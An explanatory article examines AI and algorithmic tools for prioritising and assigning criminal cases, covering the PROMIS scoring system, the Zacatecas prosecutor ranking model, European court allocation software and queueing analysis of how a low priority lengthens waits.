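# AI for prioritising and assigning criminal cases, and whether advisory outputs shape results

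## What are case prioritisation and assignment tools?

Case prioritisation and assignment tools are software that police forces, prosecutors' offices, courts and probation services use to decide which open criminal cases get attention first (prioritisation) and which judge, prosecutor, investigator or supervising officer handles each one (assignment). The simplest tools apply a written rule or draw a name at random. Others predict how a case is likely to turn out, or read the file and suggest what to do with it. Agencies usually call the resulting score, ranking or recommendation advisory, meaning that an official may lawfully ignore it. A person still decides whether to charge, convict or release.

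### From report to supervision

At almost every stage of the criminal process, someone has to choose which case to handle next, because there is nearly always too little time for all of them. Suppose a householder reports a burglary. A police call handler decides how soon to send an officer, and a supervisor or crime-management unit then decides whether to pass the report to an investigator at all. This quick first sorting of cases into those to pursue now, later or not at all is called triage. If the report is to be investigated, a supervisor assigns it to a detective, who already has other open cases and must decide which to work on next.

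Once the police have a suspect, the file usually goes to a prosecutor, who decides whether there is enough evidence to charge and with what offence. In some countries, prosecutors direct the investigation from the start. Someone has to sort and assign cases at this stage too, and that person may not be the official designated by law. Pizarro Zúñiga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Public Prosecution*, a guide from the Justice Studies Center of the Americas, notes that the law reserves most early decisions to close or dismiss a complaint for prosecutors, but in practice administrative and support staff make many of them.

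After a defendant is charged, the court must assign the case a date, a courtroom and a judge. British lawyers call this listing, and Americans call it docketing or calendaring. A defendant in custody or an approaching legal deadline can move a case up the list, and a trial that overruns can push another one back. Listing determines which judge hears the case and how long witnesses wait to testify, during which their memories may fade. After a conviction, a probation service may assign the offender a supervising officer and decide how closely to supervise them. Risk scores already influence some decisions late in the process in England and Wales. According to *United Kingdom*, a page in the University of Oxford's online atlas of AI in criminal justice, a "low" risk score can often mean that a person is released on the papers, without a hearing.

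### How the tools work

Many court systems use fixed rules, often combined with a random draw. The Greek Ministry of Justice's *ΕΦΑΡΜΟΓΕΣ ΤΝ ΣΤΑ ΔΙΚΑΣΤΙΚΑ ΣΥΣΤΗΜΑΤΑ ΚΑΤΑΓΕΓΡΑΜΜΕΝΕΣ ΑΠΟ ΤΟ ΚΕΝΤΡΟ ΠΟΡΩΝ ΚΥΒΕΡΝΟΔΙΚΑΙΟΣΥΝΗΣ* (2026), a copy of a Council of Europe register of court technology, includes several. Lithuania's module, which dates from 2010, allocates cases at random among judges, but takes account of the type of case, the judges' specialisms and how many cases each has recently received. Italy's GIADA, from 2015, assigns trials to criminal judges and organises the first hearing. It also weights each case (negligent manslaughter counts as difficult, for example), so that judges' shares reflect difficulty as well as the number of files. Poland's SLPS draws judges at random and users cannot interfere with the draw, so the system assigns the judge rather than advising on the choice.

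A statistical score combines a few facts in a formula that a person can read. Probation staff in England and Wales use one called the Offender Group Reconviction Scale. It estimates a person's chance of reoffending within two years, using their age at sentence, gender, current offence, number of earlier convictions and cautions, age at the first of these, and how quickly they accumulated. An office can sort its caseload by this score, although each score describes a person rather than a case. Police forces can similarly sort crime reports by a solvability score, which estimates how likely an investigation is to identify or charge a suspect.

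Machine-learned models usually use more variables and derive the way to combine them from past cases, which tends to make it harder to explain why one case ranks above another. Durham Constabulary, a police force in the north of England, used such a model until 2021. Its Harm Assessment Risk Tool combined the results of many decision trees, which together used 34 variables, to classify people under arrest as low, medium or high risk. Those in the low and medium groups could avoid prosecution by completing a rehabilitation programme. The same family of methods can rank whole cases, as a system for prosecutors in the Mexican state of Zacatecas does.

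Scheduling tools search for a timetable that fits constraints such as which judges are free, how many courtrooms are open and which deadlines are close. They do not need to predict anything about crime. An English listing tool for criminal trials tackles this scheduling problem.

Language models work on the text of the case file. According to Pizarro Zúñiga, they could identify the type of offence in a new complaint, predict how complex and how viable the case is, recommend first investigative steps, and suggest dismissal if the time limit has passed or the facts do not amount to a crime. Austrian courts have used narrower software since 2018. Austria's constitution requires a fixed distribution of work among judges, and the software reads each filing to identify which judge should receive it under that distribution.

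An agency can combine these methods. A language model might extract the facts from a police report, a formula might turn them into a score, and a supervisor might then open the files in order of score without thinking of the process as AI.

### The claim that the tools leave results alone

The argument for treating such tools lightly is that they organise work and leave legal decisions to people. *An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice* (Warren, Ballard and Anderson, 2026) gives a recent version of this argument. RAND, a research organisation, published it in May 2026 for the Council on Criminal Justice, a US policy body. The taxonomy sorts AI applications by what they do rather than by how they are built or who sells them. It places case prioritisation and assignment in a group called resource allocation, together with software that plans police patrols and software that ranks incoming emergency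 calls. On this view, the three belong together because they shape operations and services "rather than directly determine legal outcomes".

Warren and colleagues rate these tools as a moderate risk to equity. By equity risk they mean the likelihood that a tool's design, data and setting will produce unequal effects across groups, particularly by race, ethnicity and income. They state that the rating does not measure actual outcomes, so it does not show how often a recommendation changes what happens to a case.

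A separate group, case and workflow management, covers caseload systems, dockets and scheduling, and gets a low rating because its role is administrative. The trouble is that both groups assign cases. Case prioritisation systems, in the taxonomy's own description, rank cases or workloads to guide their assignment to officers, investigators or supervision staff. Caseload management systems support the assignment of cases across staff and units. A chief prosecutor shopping for software could meet the same product under either heading. The detailed entries blur things further:

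| Function in Warren and colleagues' taxonomy | Human role | Equity risk |
|---|---|---|
| Case prioritisation and assignment | Tool advises, person decides | Medium |
| Workload balancing | Tool advises, person decides | Medium |
| Caseload management | Tool advises, person decides | Low |
| Docket management | Fully automated, or tool advises | Low |
| Automated scheduling | Fully automated | Low |

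Balancing workloads is a medium risk and managing caseloads is a low one, though both are hard to do without moving files between people. Automated scheduling, which has no human involvement, is the lowest risk on the scale.

The taxonomy classes case prioritisation as prediction, and caseload management mainly as rule-based software. This distinction is sensible if the concern is equity, because a tool that learns from old arrests and charges can perpetuate old disparities in a way that a rule about equal caseloads does not. It is less helpful for judging whether a tool affects results, since a trial date set by a simple rule is just as binding on the defendant and witnesses. Warren and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they add that errors in scheduling, routing or tracking can create due process concerns, meaning threats to a fair procedure.

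Pizarro Zúñiga's guide draws the line elsewhere. It rates prioritising criminal cases as high risk, alongside software that helps prosecutors choose charges or request restrictions on a suspect before trial. It rates scheduling and workload distribution as low risk, but the workload tools it describes would do much more than count files. They would assign cases based on estimated legal complexity and each team's past performance. The two documents, published in the same year, differ on ranking cases, and neither clearly classifies assignment.

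Warren and colleagues also qualify their moderate rating with a warning that their concerns about resource allocation tools are "especially acute" when agencies treat recommendations as defaults. A default takes effect unless someone changes it, so a recommendation can become one without any change in the law or the software, because busy people stop changing it. The taxonomy does not establish how often this happens. The research behind the warning concerns a different problem, which is that speech recognition in emergency calls makes more mistakes with some accents and dialects than with others. The examples of resource allocation in use are emergency dispatch software, a trial of automated call-sorting, and workload software for probation offices, for which the source is the vendor's own product page. None of them ranks investigations or prosecutions.

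### Three ways advice could change a result

An advisory tool could plausibly shape what happens to a criminal case in three ways.

A prioritisation tool recommends a case's place in the queue. If a unit has 400 open files and time for 50, the capacity cut-off is the point in the ranked list below which staff have no time to work. A file at number 300 is well below it. No official has rejected that case or even read it, so nobody has considered the tool's recommendation and disagreed. The effect of the delay depends on whether staff reach the file later, while the evidence is still available and before the legal deadline passes.

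These tools can also influence who handles a case. Judges, prosecutors and detectives differ in experience, severity and workload. If those differences affect outcomes, a tool that assigns a burglary case to one judge rather than another changes the likely result, even if it does not assess the case itself. European institutions already treat case assignment as sensitive, even when no AI is involved. The European Commission's 2026 EU Justice Scoreboard, a yearly comparison of national court systems, reports for the first time whether judges think cases have been assigned to colleagues in breach of the allocation rules, and it treats this as a matter of judicial independence.

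These tools can also influence judgement. A prosecutor who opens a file that software has already marked "low viability" may read the witness statements with that in mind. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to accept a machine's output without weighing other evidence. Heavy workloads plausibly make it worse. Pizarro Zúñiga doubts that human oversight protects anyone's rights in Latin American offices, where caseloads make it "limited or downright impractical" and staff may lack the technical means to question a tool's reasoning even when they have time.

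An official's freedom to ignore the advice helps more on some of the three routes than on others. It directly counters influence on judgement, provided that officials use it. It does much less for a case that nobody opens. It also does little about the choice of person, because the manager who accepts a suggested assignment usually does not decide the case, and the judge or prosecutor who does may never learn that there was a suggestion. A legal right to refuse is therefore not enough to make "advisory" a fair description. Low-ranked cases would also have to get a proper look in time, the choice of person would have to make little difference to the result, and officials would have to depart from recommendations when the evidence calls for it.

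### How common the tools are

Use is patchy, and the reported examples include trials and plans as well as working systems. The CCPE (2025), the Council of Europe's advisory body of prosecutors, received answers about AI from 31 member states. Most reported that their prosecutors did not use it or were at an early stage. The clearest example of AI in use for managing work was Armenia, where prosecutors use it to organise time and resources, including the progress of cases. Danish prosecutors have no AI tools of their own but may use general-purpose ones for the same purpose. Türkiye was still developing tools for workload and timeliness, and Latvia was developing one to make decisions on petty crime more consistent. France was experimenting with predicting outcomes in routine prosecutions such as road traffic offences, with a prosecutor checking each prediction. The answers cover only prosecutors,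 and some states pointed out that their police may use AI even where prosecutors do not.

Courts have gone further, at least with allocation. CEPEJ, the Council of Europe commission that keeps the register of court technology, counts 176 tools in its *2nd Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Judiciary* (2026). CEPEJ added 51 of them in 2025, and 14 of those fall at least partly under triage, allocation and workflow. Most tools on the register are in operation, though a significant number are pilots. These totals overstate the use of AI on criminal cases. The Greek Ministry of Justice's copy of the register lists 43 systems under triage, allocation and workflow, including software for air passenger claims, diesel-emissions lawsuits and nationality applications. Some of the best-established entries, such as the Lithuanian and Polish lotteries, are systems that most people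 would not call AI.

Police use in England and Wales is older and more uneven. The University of Oxford cites research suggesting that at least 15 per cent of forces used algorithmic decision aids between 2016 and 2019, and a 2023 statement from police chiefs that 15 forces used advanced data analytics. Forces used most of the AI for organisational work such as workforce planning and triaging emergency calls. Durham stopped using its risk tool, and a Home Office-backed model meant to predict serious violence had accuracy problems and never reached officers.

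There is no comparable count for the Americas. Pizarro Zúñiga reports that many prosecutors' offices in the region use AI tools without internal rules or a national framework, but does not say how many of these tools rank or assign cases. In the United States, the Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Applications for Criminal Courts* (2020) named staffing and case management among the functions that might benefit from AI. Six years later, Warren and colleagues found little comprehensive data on adoption. Their taxonomy deliberately includes research projects and products on the market, so a tool's inclusion does not prove that anyone uses it.

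Knowing that a tool is in use also does little to show how it affects cases. CEPEJ found that countries have no systematic way of collecting data on the impact of their AI applications.

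## How does a prosecutor's office rank its cases by machine?

Some of the best evidence on whether ranking cases changes anything comes from one of the oldest systems, the Prosecutor's Management Information System (PROMIS). Prosecutors in Washington, D.C., began using it to score cases by computer in January 1971. The office considered about 16,000 allegations a year, a little over half of them serious misdemeanours and the rest felonies. A different lawyer handled each stage of a misdemeanour and each early stage of a felony, and a trial lawyer might first see a misdemeanour file minutes before arguing it. PROMIS was meant to give a big city's chief prosecutor the sense a small-town prosecutor already has of how each case compares with the others.

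### The PROMIS scores

The scoring rule appears in INSLAW's *Uniform Case Evaluation and Rating* (1976), one of 21 briefing papers in which the Institute for Law and Social Research (INSLAW) explained the system to other cities. A screening prosecutor filled in a worksheet with the arresting officer, and the computer turned the answers into one score for the crime and another for the defendant. The main weights were:

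| Score | Fact recorded | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Crime | Each person killed | 26 |
| Crime | Each person hospitalised | 7 |
| Crime | Defendant had a gun or a replica | 5 |
| Crime | Each person threatened with a weapon | 4 |
| Crime | Each person treated and released | 4 |
| Crime | Each vehicle stolen | 2 |
| Crime | Each building forcibly entered | 1 |
| Crime | Property stolen or damaged | 1 to 4, by value |
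| Defendant | Arrested in the last five years | 10 |
| Defendant | More than one previous arrest | 5 |
| Defendant | More than one previous arrest for crimes against the person | 5 |
| Defendant | Has used an alias | 2.5 |

A break-in in which $500 of property is stolen and nobody is hurt or threatened scores 4, while threatening someone with a gun and putting them in hospital scores 16.

PROMIS sorted the misdemeanours due for trial on a given day by the defendant's score, and used the crime score only to break ties. A person with two previous arrests, one of them recent, would therefore rank above someone arrested for the first time, however much worse the second person's alleged crime was. INSLAW's sample list has an unlawful entry with a crime score of 1 in fourth place, because the defendant scored 18.

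The defendant's score counted arrests, whether or not they had led to a conviction, because conviction records were not routinely available at screening. Earlier arrests alone could therefore move a new case up the list. A prosecutor could also tick an override box to send a case to the top, for example because the incident had serious racial overtones. INSLAW describes no box for moving a case down.

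The crime weights came from an index that the criminologists Thorsten Sellin and Marvin Wolfgang published in 1964, based on how serious people judged different crimes to be. By the time Roth wrote *Prosecutor Perceptions of Crime Seriousness* (1978), at least 91 jurisdictions had installed PROMIS or were installing it, and some doubted that these old judgements applied to their own cities. Roth collected new ratings from 909 respondents in prosecutors' offices. They rated a fatal assault about twice as serious as one that put the victim in hospital, compared with almost four times as serious in the original index. Some prosecutors argued that an attacker does not fully control whether the victim dies. The index also had no validated score for drug offences, which made up a large share of the work. Installing the formula therefore meant adopting a policy about which harms matter.

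### What the Washington ranking changed

According to INSLAW's *Special Litigation (Major Violators) Unit* (1976), PROMIS printed the ranking of misdemeanour cases five days before trial, and the head of a special unit picked the most serious for its six to eight lawyers. They interviewed witnesses and arranged for them to come to court, followed up on laboratory results, put the file in order and handed it to the trial lawyer. INSLAW reports a conviction rate 25 per cent higher for these cases than for others.

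That figure may reflect the choice of cases as well as the extra work they received. In *Curbing the Repeat Offender*, INSLAW's own later study, from 1977, of Washington felonies from 1973 and 1974, cases against repeat offenders were more likely to end in conviction even though prosecutors gave them no special effort. Witness problems were less common in these cases, and prosecutors had more leverage in plea bargaining. A list that put repeat offenders first may have selected misdemeanours that were easier to win anyway.

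The same study tested whether the office followed its own policy of giving repeat offenders priority in felony cases. INSLAW measured effort by the number of days the office kept a case open, and compared it with the defendant's record, the seriousness of the crime and the strength of the evidence. The record had virtually no independent influence on effort, which was about ten times as sensitive to the strength of the evidence as to the seriousness of the crime. Days are a rough measure of work, since a neglected file can also stay open for a long time. However, INSLAW pointed out that cases with indictments and trials did stay open longer.

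Senior prosecutors were surprised, because they thought they had been giving these cases priority. PROMIS had for years been calculating a score for each felony defendant's record, but INSLAW found little sign that anyone used it, so the score apparently had little effect in Washington. Charles Work, who ran the division for most of 1973 and had championed PROMIS, wrote in the foreword that policy guidelines had not been enough without a mechanism for carrying them out. The office created a felony unit for repeat offenders in 1976.

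Extra attention does not guarantee a different result either. In *Investment of Prosecution Resources in Career Criminal Cases*, Rhodes (1980) used lawyers' daily time sheets to study a special unit in Los Angeles County. The unit spent nearly 60 hours on a case that ended in a guilty plea, compared with eight or nine for an ordinary burglary or robbery. A jury trial took it about 185 hours, compared with 24 for an ordinary burglary and 39 for a robbery. The unit's lawyers started earlier and spent far more time with witnesses. After allowing for the number of charges, the witnesses and the harm done, Rhodes found no statistically significant effect on the chance of conviction, and could not show that the unit secured more prison sentences. He urged caution, because only 5 per cent of the cases analysed were the unit's and they may have been harder to win in ways the data did not capture.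 The study leaves the benefit of the extra hours unproven, and other cases could have had those hours.

### How the Zacatecas system works

PROMIS ranked cases by the defendant's current and past alleged conduct, while the Zacatecas system in Mexico ranks them by how likely they are to leave a prosecutor's caseload. *Designing AI for Prosecutorial Governance* (Sobrino, Hernández and colleagues, 2026) describes the Zacatecas system's design. Most of the team work at the Tecnológico de Monterrey, a Mexican university, and the others work for the state prosecutor's office, which one of them heads.

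The office's backlog grows every month because it registers an average of 1,831 new cases but formally closes only 746 and resolves another 217 through alternatives such as settlement. By August 2024 about 55,000 files from earlier years were still open. The system serves the early-attention unit, which receives complaints, carries out the first investigation and either resolves a case quickly or sends it on. Other units handle simpler cases with a known suspect, complex investigations and cases with no suspect.

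The data come from the office's case management system, which has recorded every investigation in the state since January 2014. It logs events such as arrests, transfers and warrants, but the evidence and most of the documents remain on paper. Staff sometimes enter updates in batches, so dates can be wrong by up to a week. From these records, Sobrino and colleagues built five groups of features, the variables from which a model makes its prediction:

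- Case characteristics include the type of crime, whether the police had already arrested someone, how long the file has been open, and how many events staff have logged over the last three months to two years.
- Investigation milestones include arrest warrants, pre-trial detention, referrals to conciliation and orders sending a case towards trial.
- Lawyer activity covers the assigned prosecutor's caseload, record of closing cases and rank among colleagues.
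- Unit indicators measure the same kind of workload and performance for whole units.
- Crime-type totals describe how often the office has closed similar offences in the past.

Because of the third group, a file's rank can depend partly on which prosecutor has it. If a prosecutor rarely closes cases, the model can learn to score all of that prosecutor's files lower.

The model learns to predict whether a case will be "finalised" within six months. In the early-attention unit, a case counts as finalised when it leaves the unit, whether it goes to another unit for further work or ends because no further action is feasible.

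The researchers tested the models on past data. They picked a date in 2023, trained each model only on what the office knew by then, and used it to rank the unit's open cases. They checked how many of the top 300 finished within six months, then repeated the process with later dates into 2024. This method, called rolling validation, stops a model from learning from events that had not happened yet. Precision@300 is the share of the 300 top-ranked cases that finished within the six months.

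| How the 300 cases were chosen | Precision@300 | Finished within six months |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest (many decision trees combined) | 0.735 | about 220 |
| Extra trees (a variant of the random forest) | 0.691 | about 207 |
| Logistic regression (a weighted formula) | 0.618 | about 185 |
| Single decision tree | 0.573 | about 172 |
| Random choice | 0.258 | about 77 |
| Past closure rate for that type of crime | 0.253 | about 76 |

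The best model was a strong predictor of which cases would finish. It identified about 220 that did, compared with 76 for a ranking by past closure rates, and its performance held up on newer data running to January 2025.

The comparison with closure rates makes the method look a little better than it is, though, because ranking by closure rate did no better than chance. Crime type alone, such as theft or assault, is evidently a poor predictor of whether a case will leave this unit soon. Logistic regression is a stronger baseline, finding about 185 of the cases with a much simpler formula. An even simpler rule, such as putting the files with the most recent activity first, might also do well, but Sobrino and colleagues do not report one. The method worked less well in the unit for cases without a suspect, where precision was much lower and the models only modestly beat the closure-rate ranking.

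### Predicting a finish and causing one

The researchers tested the models on cases that prosecutors had handled without the list. About 74 per cent of the cases the random forest would have listed finished anyway. The figure therefore measures the accuracy of the prediction but not the benefit of the list.

Suppose file A has a 90 per cent chance of finishing within six months under ordinary handling and a 93 per cent chance with priority. File B has a 30 per cent chance under ordinary handling and a 55 per cent chance with priority. The Zacatecas model would rank A well above B, even though priority would raise A's chance by only 3 percentage points and B's by 25. In general, the benefit of priority is *p₁ − p₀*, where *p₀* is the chance of finishing under ordinary handling and *p₁* is the chance with priority, but the model estimates only *p₀*.

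If 220 of the 300 listed cases will finish within six months regardless, extra attention can add at most 80 to that total. It might also make the 220 finish sooner, which could matter a great deal to the people involved, but Precision@300 does not measure speed within the six months.

Simply reversing the list could waste attention, because many cases at the bottom may have no witnesses and no usable evidence. Some near the top may need only a signature, and a quick reminder could be useful. The office cannot identify either kind of case from historical records of which cases finished. INSLAW's 1977 study had already distinguished the strength of the evidence from how far more work could improve it, and pointed out that a low predicted chance of conviction has several possible meanings. The defendant might be innocent, the evidence might be beyond repair, or the case might need an investigator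 this week.

The features that drive the predictions add to this worry. The most useful ones recorded procedural movement, and the strongest predictor was how many times in the past year a transfer between units had created a new entry for the case. An initial arrest by police and general statistics about the type of crime mattered less. So the model mostly finds cases that officials have recently worked on. Because a transfer out of the unit also counts as finishing a case, the model is partly predicting that files that have moved will move again.

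If staff start to follow the list, the ranking could reinforce itself. Staff work on a listed case, their work adds events to the database, and those events help keep the case on the list until it finishes. A complaint that nobody has touched since it arrived has little in its record to move it up the list. Sobrino and colleagues acknowledge the related risk that the ranking may favour case types and places in which cases have historically moved faster.

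The target also doesn't measure how serious a case is. A minor complaint that the unit is about to close and an assault that it is about to send to investigators can have the same score. The ranking doesn't reflect the harm to the victim, the danger of another offence or whether finishing the case was the right result. An office that judged its staff by completions could improve its figures by closing weak cases faster, which might be sensible but is far from what most people would mean by prioritising crime.

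The unit may not have time for 300 cases. The system lists that many every week for this one unit, while the whole office formally closes 746 cases a month. The same file can reappear from week to week, so there are fewer different cases than the weekly figure implies. But if prosecutors cannot get through the list, they will be choosing which of its cases to handle, either by their own judgment or by working down from the top.

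### The 1,000 cases at the bottom

The system also produces a second weekly list, of the 1,000 open cases least likely to finish within six months. It is meant to find files that may have passed the limitation period (*prescripción* in Mexican law), after which the state can no longer prosecute. Cases in the middle of the ranking appear on neither list.

The database does not contain enough detail to work out each case's limitation period, so the researchers estimate it from the state's penal code. The period is one year for an offence punishable only by a fine and two years for one punishable only by the loss or suspension of rights. For an offence that carries prison, it is the midpoint between the minimum and maximum sentence, but never less than three years. For example, an offence punishable by two to ten years in prison has a period of six years. Certain sexual offences against children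 and people who cannot legally consent have no limitation period, and the screening leaves them out.

A category such as theft covers several offences with different penalties, depending on the value taken and whether the thief used violence, so the main estimate averages their limitation periods. By that estimate, an average of 319 of the 1,000 cases the random forest ranked lowest may have expired. The number would fall to about 110 if every case were the gravest offence in its category, and rise to about 652 if every case were the mildest. Sobrino and colleagues give two incompatible figures for a random selection of cases, 230.3 in the text and 50.95 in the tables, so it is unclear how much the ranking improves on chance on this measure.

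The list could save some of these cases. About 209 of the 319 would still be within time if they turned out to involve the gravest version of the offence, which a prosecutor could check by opening the file. A warning would arguably do most good for the other 680 or so files, which have not passed even the average limit and which nobody expects to finish soon. But the planned review concentrates on files already past the estimated limit. To prevent cases from expiring, the office would need to flag them some months before the deadline.

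The list could also easily tempt a busy supervisor to close low-ranked, probably expired files in bulk. Some of those files could still be open to prosecution, because the estimate ignores legal acts that interrupt the limitation period. Sobrino and colleagues warn against treating a flag as a legal finding and want a person to check each case. They also plan to record what staff do after each recommendation, how long they take, and how often a review confirms that the period has expired. Pizarro Zúñiga puts AI that affects early decisions about limitation in the same high-risk class as case prioritisation, so both Zacatecas lists seem to belong there.

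### Fairness checks and the planned trial

To check whether the ranking treats places and types of crime differently, Sobrino and colleagues compared how often cases from each group reached the list and how accurate the predictions were. Results were fairly stable for the municipality of Zacatecas, which has the most cases, and varied more in smaller municipalities. Most crime types had results similar to those for simple theft, the reference category, but property damage differed. The researchers suggest that differences in caseloads and procedures explain the gaps, and call the checks preliminary. They do not publish figures for each group or report results by the sex, income or ethnicity of victims or suspects. Even if the predictions were equally accurate for every group, a town with slow prosecutors could be at a disadvantage, because the model could correctly predict that its cases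 will not finish and rank them low.

The more important test is a randomised trial. Each week for six weeks, the model will pick the 600 cases most likely to finish. The researchers will randomly assign 300 of them to priority review and leave the rest to the normal process. No case can enter twice, so the trial should include about 1,800 prioritised cases and 1,800 controls. The researchers will follow each case for six months and compare how many in each group finish and how quickly. They do not plan to tell prosecutors which group a case is in, but staff will probably notice which cases are marked for priority. The January 2026 paper describes this design and reports no results.

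Random assignment accounts for cases that would have finished anyway, because both groups should contain equal numbers of them. It does not prevent the same prosecutors from shifting their time between the groups. Suppose 210 of the 300 cases in each group would finish without the list. Staff then take time from the controls to work on the marked cases, so 230 marked cases and 190 controls finish. The trial would show a gain of 40 cases, or 13 percentage points, although the unit still finished 420 cases in total and the list only changed whose case came first. Staff could also take time from cases outside the trial, and the comparison would miss that loss.

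A safer design would switch the list on and off for whole teams or periods and count every case the office finishes. Without that, the researchers could at least publish how many cases the unit completed in total before and during the trial.

Both groups come from the top of the same ranking, so the trial tests whether it helps to put cases that are likely to finish on a priority list, not whether the model chose the right cases. A list of the 300 oldest or 300 most serious cases might produce a larger gain from the same amount of attention. Adding a group chosen by a different rule would show whether the machine learning is worth having.

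### Tools that predict something else

Other offices have asked for different predictions. A scoring chart from the same period as PROMIS, *System for Manual Evaluation of Case Processing in the Prosecutor's Office* (1972), gave points for the seriousness of the offence, the seriousness of the defendant and the probability of conviction at trial. INSLAW later proposed a computer version that used the same three factors and let each office set their weights. This has an advantage over a single target because the chief prosecutor has to state openly how much seriousness should offset a lower chance of conviction. It still does not estimate how much a prosecutor's attention would change the outcome of a case.

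In Italy, a project involving the Turin prosecutor's office would use AI mainly to assign each case to the right prosecutor or unit. The office receives about 540 crime reports a day, roughly three quarters of them with no known suspect. *Integrating Human-in-the-Loop AI Systems in the Italian Judicial System* (Cerini, Deidda and colleagues, April 2026) proposes software that would read the scanned documents, extract the people, places and events, and rank possible offences, with a confidence score and supporting passages for each. It would then suggest a prosecutor or unit based on the offence, the location, specialist groups and current workloads, and point out possible links to other investigations. A member of staff would accept or correct each step.

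This system ranks possible labels for a single case, so it doesn't move one case ahead of another. Its target is also easier to check than the one in Zacatecas, because a lawyer can read the report and say whether the suggested offence is right. But a wrong label could send a case to the wrong specialists, and Cerini and colleagues warn that even classification, which seems neutral, can harm vulnerable groups if the data reflect unequal policing or reporting. They also want to retrain the models on staff corrections. That would work well only if staff check the labels carefully, because the models would learn any mistake that everyone accepts as a correct answer. The project is a proposal and has no measured results yet.

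Chile's public prosecutors have a narrower tool, Fiscal HeredIA. Pizarro Zúñiga says it searches large collections of case documents, picks out names, bank accounts, email addresses and telephone numbers, and connects information scattered across files. A prosecutor can search by meaning as well as by exact words. The tool does not rank cases against each other, so the question of whose case should wait does not arise. It could still affect a case by surfacing one document and leaving another unread, so a test of the tool would have to measure what the search misses.

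## When does a place in the queue settle what happens to a case?

A low place in a ranked list does little harm if staff will reach the end of the list next week, but it can end a case if they never get that far. Suppose an office has *N* open cases and time to handle only *K* of them. If staff work down the ranking, it determines which *N − K* cases go unhandled, even though nobody has decided to drop them.

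Staff in the unit with 400 open files and time for 50 may choose any 50, but someone would have to read the other 350 to find out whether any of them deserved a place. At 15 minutes a file, that would take nearly 90 hours, which the ranking was meant to save. A supervisor who moves one file above the capacity cut-off also pushes another below it.

When a unit has time for only 50 of its 400 files, a small difference in score can decide whether a prosecutor works on a case. Files 50 and 51 may be almost identical, but the prosecutor works only on file 50. If the unit ranks its files again every week and enough new ones score higher, a prosecutor may never get to file 51. If the unit had time for all 400, the ranking would only affect the order in which staff opened them.

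### How priorities divide up the waiting

Courts do eventually hear many low-priority cases, so the usual cost of a low rank is a longer wait. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, shows how much longer. Imagine a single courtroom, with high-priority and low-priority cases arriving at random. Whenever a trial ends, the judge starts the high-priority case that has waited longest, and takes a low-priority case only if no high-priority one is waiting. The judge never interrupts a trial. The average waits are then:

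*W₁ = W₀ / (1 − ρ₁)*

*W₂ = W₀ / ((1 − ρ₁)(1 − ρ₁ − ρ₂))*

- *W₁* and *W₂* are the average waits for high-priority and low-priority cases, from arrival to the start of the trial.
- *ρ₁* and *ρ₂* (the Greek letter rho) are the shares of the courtroom's time that the high-priority and low-priority cases need. Each is the number of arrivals a week multiplied by the average length of a trial in weeks.
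- *W₀* is the average time a new case waits for the current trial to end, counting zero when the courtroom is free.

The formulas come from adding up the work the court does before it reaches a new case. A high-priority case waits for the current trial to end and for the high-priority cases ahead of it, which on average need *ρ₁W₁* weeks of court time. So *W₁ = W₀ + ρ₁W₁*, which rearranges to the formula for *W₁*. A low-priority case waits for the current trial and for all the cases already ahead of it, which need *ρ₁W₁ + ρ₂W₂* weeks. It also waits for the high-priority cases that arrive later and overtake it, which need another *ρ₁W₂*. So *W₂ = W₀ + ρ₁W₁ + ρ₂W₂ + ρ₁W₂*, which rearranges to the formula for *W₂*.

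Now suppose that trials last one week on average and that their lengths follow an exponential distribution. Most are short, a few are very long, and a trial in progress has on average another week to run, however long it has already lasted. Each week brings an average of 0.50 high-priority cases and 0.45 low-priority ones, so the courtroom is busy 95 per cent of the time and *W₀* is 0.95 weeks. High-priority cases wait an average of 0.95 / 0.50 = 1.9 weeks, and low-priority cases wait an average of 0.95 / (0.50 × 0.05) = 38 weeks. If the judge took cases in order of arrival, both groups would wait an average of 0.95 / 0.05 = 19 weeks.

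The average wait is 19 weeks with or without priorities, since (0.50 × 1.9 + 0.45 × 38) / 0.95 = 19. Priorities create no extra court time. They shorten the wait for each high-priority case by about 17 weeks and lengthen it for each low-priority case by 19, and the totals balance because there are slightly more high-priority cases.

The gap between the two groups depends heavily on how busy the courtroom is. In this table, the high-priority arrivals stay at 0.50 a week and only the low-priority arrivals change:

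| Low-priority arrivals a week | Courtroom busy | High-priority wait | Low-priority wait | Wait without priorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 60% | 1.2 weeks | 3 weeks | 1.5 weeks |
| 0.30 | 80% | 1.6 weeks | 8 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 0.45 | 95% | 1.9 weeks | 38 weeks | 19 weeks |
| 0.49 | 99% | 2.0 weeks | 198 weeks | 99 weeks |

In a courtroom with time to spare, a low rank delays a case by less than two weeks. When the courtroom is nearly full, two more cases a year add about three years to the low-priority wait and roughly half a day to the high-priority wait. Officials who mainly see urgent cases could easily miss the low-priority delays.

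Real courts have several courtrooms and book dates in advance, so these figures illustrate the pattern and do not predict actual waits. The average also stays the same only if both groups have trials of similar length. Putting short trials first reduces it, because fewer people wait behind long ones. The Judiciary of England and Wales' *Practice Direction on Listing in the Criminal Courts* (2026), in force since 1 October, lets courts use this effect by setting aside time for short cases that have a realistic prospect of ending without a full trial, and hearing them earlier than their priority would otherwise justify.

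### When more cases arrive than leave

If the cases need more time than the courtroom has, the low-priority queue grows without limit. If 0.60 low-priority cases arrived each week, high-priority cases would still wait only about two weeks. But the judge would have time for only 0.50 low-priority trials a week, so the backlog would grow by about five cases a year. The wait would keep growing until cases started to leave the queue without a trial, for example because a witness gave up or a legal deadline passed.

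The Zacatecas prosecutor's office seems to be in this position. In an average month, it receives 868 more new cases than it formally closes or settles through alternative resolution, so almost half of all new cases appear not to be offset by a closure or resolution.

The real gap is probably smaller than 868 files a month. Sobrino and colleagues took these averages from data covering 2014 to 2024. If the backlog had grown by 868 files every month since January 2014, the office would have had about 111,000 open files by August 2024. It actually had about 55,000 from earlier years, plus at most about 15,000 opened in 2024. So at least 40,000 files must have left in ways the two counts omit, probably including cases that went to court or to another jurisdiction. This suggests that the backlog grew by about 430 to 540 files a month. The counts also leave out any work staff did on files that stayed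 open.

Even at the lower rate, the office cannot finish everything, and the limitation period will run out on some of the cases it leaves. Sobrino and colleagues found that the number of low-ranked files past their estimated limitation period rose steadily from July 2023 to March 2024. The number also rose among files picked at random, so the backlog was causing cases to expire before anyone used the ranking. If staff followed the ranking, it would influence which cases expired.

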